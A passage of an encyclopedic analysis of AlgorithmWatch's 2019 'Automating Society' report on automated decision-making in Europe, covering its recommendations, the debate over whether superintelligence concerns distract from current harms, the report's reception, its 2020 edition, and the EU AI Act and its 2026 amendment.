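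Völkerrechtsblog's *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (2019) described the underlying problem more generally: the law protects each person's privacy and autonomy, while fairness, participation and pluralism are interests of groups or of society. AlgorithmWatch asked for a discussion of new rules and for creative uses of old ones, such as applying equal-pay law to platform work, but offered no finished solution. Equal-pay law is a promising model because it compares what groups receive. A similar rule for the police could compare the number of stops in neighbourhoods where residents report similar amounts of crime, without requiring anyone to prove that the software had singled them out.

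### Judging the whole system

This recommendation follows from the broad definition of an ADM system. Besides accuracy and motives, AlgorithmWatch wanted people to examine who develops a system and how an authority buys it.

A program that looks for welfare fraud can be unfair even if it never accuses an innocent person. If the authority runs it only in poor districts, people who cheat elsewhere escape, and only the poor are checked. An auditor who examined only the code or the accuracy of the results would miss this unfairness, because it comes from the choice of where to use the program.

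The purchase contract determines whether an authority gets the source code, usable documentation and the right to have outsiders test the program. An audit of the Danish debt collection program could have found faults, and a better contract might have given the tax authority the knowledge to correct them.

This approach is hard to turn into a legal test because a judge needs to know which answers make a system unlawful, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't say. For example, the reason for automating may be budget cuts, but elected politicians may lawfully make those, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists a country's economic well-being among the aims that can justify interfering with private life. Motives are also hard to prove, because councillors who vote for the same purchase may have different reasons, and the official explanation is likely to be the most respectable one.

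Courts apply a similar test, called proportionality. They examine whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, whether something less intrusive would achieve it, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. This covers AlgorithmWatch's question of whether a problem could be addressed in another way, but judges usually accept the government's aim. The impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky data processing are limited in the same way, because an organisation must show that the processing is necessary for its purpose but does not have to show that the purpose is wise.

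The approach would work better if authorities had to give reasons before buying a system. A law could require them to publish what problem they want to solve, which alternatives they considered and what will happen to their staff. A court could check that they had done so, and voters could judge the reasons.

### Superintelligence as speculation

AlgorithmWatch called discussions of superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people) a "distraction" from the question of how to deal with current developments, because they were at the time based on "mere speculation". In the launch press release, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *When Machines Decide* (2019), Spielkamp went further and called such ideas "practically irrelevant".

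The word "therefore" connects two claims that need separate evidence. People can speculate without neglecting anything else, and a discussion based on solid facts can still draw attention away from a more urgent one.

The claim about speculation was reasonable in January 2019, but it is out of date. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. On 20 November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The tasks are largely about software, so the results do not show that models will soon surpass people at everything. But they do measure abilities that AI would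 need to improve itself.

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules, and its proposal does not prove that superintelligence is near. Still, legislators now have a specific proposal to examine, which makes the phrase "practically irrelevant" hard to defend.

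*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) defended the older view. It argued that people should become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future, because nobody had seen AI improve itself repeatedly or strategically pursue its own goals in 60 years of research. This is weak evidence about much more capable systems, since for most of those 60 years no system could have done either, whether or not the danger was real.

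Even a speculative risk may deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises a *Nature* editorial for wanting to set existential risk aside, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. AlgorithmWatch's wording also allows debate about "imminent" developments, and people cannot settle their disagreement over whether superintelligence is imminent without discussing it.

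### Superintelligence as a distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment rated what AI could cause. Those in the second rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be, and those in the third rated all three.

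If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found. The p-value, adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
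|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven differences suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it, but that study had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect in Britain. The headlines worked as intended, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the third study, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than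 existential ones.

The best reply on AlgorithmWatch's behalf is that it was more worried about policymakers than newspaper readers. A person can rate two dangers as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on one subject can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

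Penner's EU chapter contains an example that AlgorithmWatch could have used to show how a remote question, in this case the legal status of robots, can distract lawmakers. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", liable for damage they cause. About 285 politicians, researchers and other experts signed an open letter against the idea. Meanwhile the Parliament's legal affairs committee held a public consultation on robotics and AI, and neither the general questionnaire nor the one for experts asked about automated decisions.

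The same chapter also contains a counterexample, a May 2017 opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions. The committee listed superintelligence among eleven areas of concern, alongside privacy, work and transparency, and demanded that people be able to trace and understand the decisions of AI systems afterwards. Penner praised the opinion as unusually precise. National AI strategies that neglected automated decisions mostly focused on investment and competitiveness instead.

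*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined the effects on institutions and found little support for the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate problems. Attention to those problems had not fallen, and in some cases it had grown, though it might have grown faster without the discussion of existential risk. To find out, researchers would have to compare how parliaments, regulators and funders divided their time and money before and after existential risk became prominent. AlgorithmWatch had no such evidence in 2019, and the case for its claim remains weak.

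### Oversight, training and civil liberties groups

Different bodies supervise automated cars, financial trading and credit scoring. AlgorithmWatch considered this sensible, because each field requires its own knowledge, but doubted that many of these bodies could examine a modern system for bias. It therefore asked governments to fund applied research that would help existing bodies catch up, or to create new bodies. It also wanted expert help for parliaments and courts, which have to supervise the government's own systems.

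The dispute over Italian teacher transfers supports this, since it took university engineers to work out what the program did. But the Finnish tribunal that banned a credit company's scoring needed no advanced analysis, because the company scored people on their sex and mother tongue, which made the discrimination obvious. In such cases, access to the scoring rules and the power to act on them matter more than technical skill.

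The report recommends training officials because public authorities use automated systems at borders, in policing and in welfare, where mistakes can do great harm, and often buy them from contractors. Officials must be able to develop such systems themselves or at least supervise the contractors. AlgorithmWatch proposed public research institutes, in the member states and at EU level, to teach and advise officials. Müller-Eiselt singled out this recommendation at the launch. Courses for citizens would help less, because a jobseeker who understands algorithmic bias still cannot see how a labour office's program works.

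In its press release, Bertelsmann Stiftung compared funding in two countries to show how far apart the member states were. Spain's government was spending €4 million to help 400 companies go digital, while a private foundation in Sweden had given two universities €100 million for research on AI and related fields. But the first was a business subsidy and the second a research grant, and neither paid for anyone to examine the consequences of automation, the gap the recommendation addressed.

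AlgorithmWatch wanted civil liberties groups involved because some governments claimed to have consulted "civil society" when they had heard only from academics, computer scientists, lawyers or think tanks. Such a consultation could leave out the people most likely to object, and AlgorithmWatch warned that it might be "mere window dressing". It did not name the governments, so readers cannot check the accusation. AlgorithmWatch also stood to gain, because it was a campaigning organisation asking for groups like itself to be consulted and, in another recommendation, to receive public and foundation money. But the survey gives the request some support: Panoptykon obtained the rules used to score unemployed people in Poland, and civil rights groups took the Dutch state to court over SyRI.

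## How Brussels received the report and what followed

AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung presented *Automating Society* in the European Parliament on 29 January 2019, the day they published it. Three members of the Parliament hosted the event: Liisa Jaakonsaari (Social Democrats), Julia Reda, now Felix Reda (Greens), and Michał Boni (European People's Party). AlgorithmWatch planned ninety minutes for a welcome by Müller-Eiselt, a presentation by Spielkamp, comments from the hosts, a panel discussion and questions from the audience.

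Only two of the four panellists came from outside the project. Ursula Pachl was deputy director general of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and belonged to the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI. Prabhat Agarwal was deputy head of the Commission's unit for e-commerce and online platforms. The other two were Spielkamp and Ruckenstein, who had co-written the Finnish chapter, and Alfter moderated. The panel was a good way to publicise the survey, but with so few outsiders it was a poor test of the findings. AlgorithmWatch posted a video of the discussion, but no written account of what the politicians and experts said has been found.

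The organisation also presented the survey at Privacy Camp, a meeting of digital rights campaigners, and at CPDP, an annual data protection conference in Brussels. AlgorithmWatch invited participants to a one-hour discussion at 7:30 on the morning after the launch (*CPDP breakfast meeting*, 2019). Spielkamp and Ruckenstein also spoke about the findings at a Council of Europe session. The Council of Europe's announcement, *Blind spots*, repeats AlgorithmWatch's description of the survey without assessing it.

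Press coverage seems to have been modest. The technology publisher Packt covered the survey the next day in *AlgorithmWatch report* (2019), with a headline that gave the number of key recommendations as seven, although there are ten. The survey's most publicised example, the Finnish job applicants' email inboxes, was also one of its weakest. It came first in Bertelsmann Stiftung's press release, the invitations and the Council of Europe's announcement.

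### Official surveys after 2019

*Artificial Intelligence in public services* (Misuraca and van Noordt, 2020), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, does not list *Automating Society* among its references, although AlgorithmWatch's catalogue was obviously useful for the work. The Centre's researchers began collecting examples of AI in public services across the EU, Norway and Switzerland in May 2019, four months after the launch of AlgorithmWatch's report. The paper describes 230 of them and calls the result a first mapping.

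The two surveys had different purposes. Misuraca and van Noordt wanted to help governments adopt AI as well as understand its risks. Chatbots were the largest group in their inventory, with about fifty cases. They also concluded that governments should govern AI by extending existing regulatory tools, while AlgorithmWatch had asked lawmakers to look for new ones.

Even so, the official researchers ran into the problem that AlgorithmWatch had described. They warned that they had probably missed projects whose documents used "data science" or other general terms instead of "AI". They found 14 cases in Estonia and only five in Germany, but cautioned that the inventory was not representative. Despite having more time and official contacts than AlgorithmWatch, they could not use it to rank countries.

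In December 2020 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights came much closer to AlgorithmWatch's position in its report *Getting the Future Right*. Its researchers interviewed 91 officials and company employees who worked with AI, and ten outside experts. Everyone knew about data protection, but few had thought about other rights, such as access to justice or good administration. When organisations assessed a system before using it, they mainly examined technical questions. The agency therefore asked lawmakers to consider mandatory assessments covering all fundamental rights, for companies as well as authorities, with the results made public as far as possible.

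The agency based this proposal on its own interviews, so the similarity does not show that it was following AlgorithmWatch. In its February 2020 White Paper on AI, which outlined the later regulation, the Commission also considered it "essential" that public administrations "rapidly begin to deploy" products that rely on AI (quoted in Misuraca and van Noordt). None of AlgorithmWatch's ten recommendations called for faster adoption.

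### The 2020 edition

AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung launched a second edition at an online event on 28 October 2020. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2020* (2020) lists speakers from the Commission and the Parliament. The new edition focused on the public sector and added Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland to the original twelve countries. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report* set out plans for each country chapter to open with a reported story before listing examples, and for contributors to look for beneficial systems too.

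More than 40 researchers contributed to the second edition, which described over 100 systems. Philea, an association of foundations, linked the new mapping to a vast increase in automation over two years in its notice *Bertelsmann Stiftung and AlgorithmWatch publish mapping exploring the deployment of Automated Decision-Making* (2020). The totals cannot show such an increase, because much of the growth came from adding countries, and some of the rest may have come from more time and people. The first edition had a little over 60 cases in twelve countries, about five per country, and the second had about six per country. In *Automating Society 2020*, a presentation to journalists, Chiusi (2020) called the picture better but "still not exhaustive".

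The individual cases were stronger evidence than the count. In Britain the pandemic had forced schools to cancel final exams, and software determined pupils' grades instead. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) reported that about 40% of the results were worse than expected and that already disadvantaged pupils suffered most. After protests the government accepted the teachers' assessments. The foundation also reported that an automated system in Portugal had cut prescription fraud by 80% in a year. It did not explain who had measured the fall or how, and the police figures in the first edition have the same weakness.

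The second edition's main new demand was for public registers of the systems that authorities use, like those in Amsterdam and Helsinki. A register would make such surveys less dependent on press reports and lawsuits. It would also help where the law punishes disclosure, as in Poland, where people who revealed information about a system for detecting illegal banking activity faced up to five years in prison. The second edition also proposed systematic, independent and documented audits, and criticised the EU for letting commercial and geopolitical rivalry with the United States and China drive its policy.

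No third European edition seems to have followed, although neither publisher appears to have announced an end to the series.

### What the AI Act adopted

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. The Act prohibits some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, including many in recruitment, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. It leaves most other uses alone.

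AlgorithmWatch did not call for any bans in its ten recommendations of 2019, but the Act prohibits several practices related to those in the survey. In *AI Act deal*, Müller and Spielkamp welcomed a partial ban on predictive policing and a ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. The policing ban covers predictions about individuals that rest solely on profiling or personality traits, so it does not apply to software that forecasts burglaries by neighbourhood, AlgorithmWatch's main example of a gap in the law. The emotion recognition ban does not extend to borders, so a lie detector like iBorderCtrl would be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

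Two other provisions match AlgorithmWatch's later demands. The first is an EU database in which providers must register high-risk systems and public authorities must register their use of them. The second is the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which an organisation examines how a system could harm people before using it. When the European Parliament supported both in 2023, Aszódi's *EU Parliament vote on AI Act* counted them among AlgorithmWatch's core demands. The Parliament wanted every organisation that uses a high-risk system to carry out the assessment, but the final law limits the duty mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

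The Act also gives people a right to complain and a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The right to an explanation adds to Article 22 of the GDPR because it can apply even when a human makes the final decision.

### Agreement and influence

No evidence has come to light that the 2019 report shaped any provision of the Act. Its findings were presented to three members of the Parliament and a Commission official at the launch, but all three members left the Parliament in 2019, two years before negotiations on the Act began.

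AlgorithmWatch suggests that the impact assessments and transparency duties resulted from work done after the 2019 report. Müller and Spielkamp credited them to "intense advocacy efforts of civil society organizations" and wrote in December 2023 that AlgorithmWatch had been fighting for them for three years, so its campaign would have begun around the time of the second edition. The 2019 report's ten recommendations included neither a public register nor a fundamental rights impact assessment.

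Even the campaign's influence on the law is hard to isolate, because AlgorithmWatch worked in a coalition and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had asked for similar assessments before the Commission proposed the law. The survey may have helped indirectly by giving AlgorithmWatch a network of researchers and a reputation in Brussels, but this is a guess.

### Simple scoring systems and the word "AI"

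The EU built the AI Act around the term "artificial intelligence", contrary to AlgorithmWatch's advice. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude systems that automatically execute rules defined solely by people.

The exclusion could produce odd results for the systems in the survey. Gladsaxe's model, which gave families points for things like unemployment and missed dental appointments, would probably count as AI if software had learned the points from past cases, but probably not if officials had chosen them. A family would get the same score and the same visit from social services either way, but the Act's duties would apply only if the points had been learned. The same doubt applies to Poland's questionnaire for the unemployed and the Italian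 program for transferring teachers.

EU institutions had earlier counted more kinds of systems as AI. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act included expert systems and statistical methods, and Misuraca and van Noordt grouped 29 cases under rule-based systems and algorithmic decisions. One was a Warsaw program that calculates a score from parents' information and assigns children to nurseries.

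The narrower definition is defensible. The Act treats assessing eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so a definition covering every fixed rule could have imposed heavy duties on Denmark's uncontroversial student grant system. Article 22 of the GDPR and discrimination law also give people some protection, whatever technique a system uses. But the Act's database and impact assessments cover only systems that meet the definition, so simple systems can escape both.

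### AlgorithmWatch's verdict on the Act

AlgorithmWatch welcomed the new safeguards but objected to the exceptions. *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi, 2024) criticised "glaring loopholes", above all for national security, policing and migration. Police and migration authorities do not have to disclose their high-risk systems in the public part of the database, so outsiders know least about the authorities that can detain or deport people. Three weeks later, AlgorithmWatch judged the Act more harshly in *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Aszódi, 2024).

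Another objection concerned Article 6(3) of the Act, which lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk field. This could weaken the law considerably, but a provider cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people, a limit that matters for the systems in the 2019 survey.

### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the Act before most of the duties for high-risk systems took effect. The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, in November 2025. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced its approval on 16 June 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table combines the timeline in European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, with the deadline for public authorities in EDRi's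 *The AI Omnibus* (2026).

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual images made without consent and for child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and benefits |
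| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of early December 2026, the bans are in force, but the impact assessments and most other duties for high-risk systems are not. The main group of these duties will start sixteen months later than planned.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first of these standards, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. If the EU had kept the original date of August 2026, the duties would have started before any of these standards had appeared.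 Companies could still have complied by other means, but with less certainty.

AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and seven other organisations accepted that preparations were behind schedule but wanted the EU to respond with guidance and money for regulators. In their joint paper, they pointed out that the delay encourages companies to rush, because a company that puts a system on the market before December 2027 may avoid the high-risk duties unless it later changes the system substantially. They urged the Parliament to reject the amendment, and AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* called it a vehicle for deregulation.

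The organisations did see the failure of a Commission proposal to let providers who use the Article 6(3) exemption stay out of the public database. These providers must still register, but they no longer have to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. Without the reasons, a journalist or campaigner can see that a company has claimed the exemption but cannot judge whether the claim is justified.

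Impact assessments also remained, although organisations may now refer to parts of the data protection assessments they have already made. EDRi and its partners feared that some organisations would skip the wider assessment. They noted that a system can harm rights without processing personal data, as AlgorithmWatch had argued about burglary forecasts in 2019.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the amendment from the opposite side. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed most of those demands rather than removing them. The two criticisms can both be factually correct, since companies must still meet the postponed duties eventually, but the duties protect no one until then.

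The wait is longest in the public sector, where AlgorithmWatch found many of its most worrying cases. These duties do not apply to older high-risk systems used by public authorities until August 2030, more than eleven years after the report's launch in the European Parliament.
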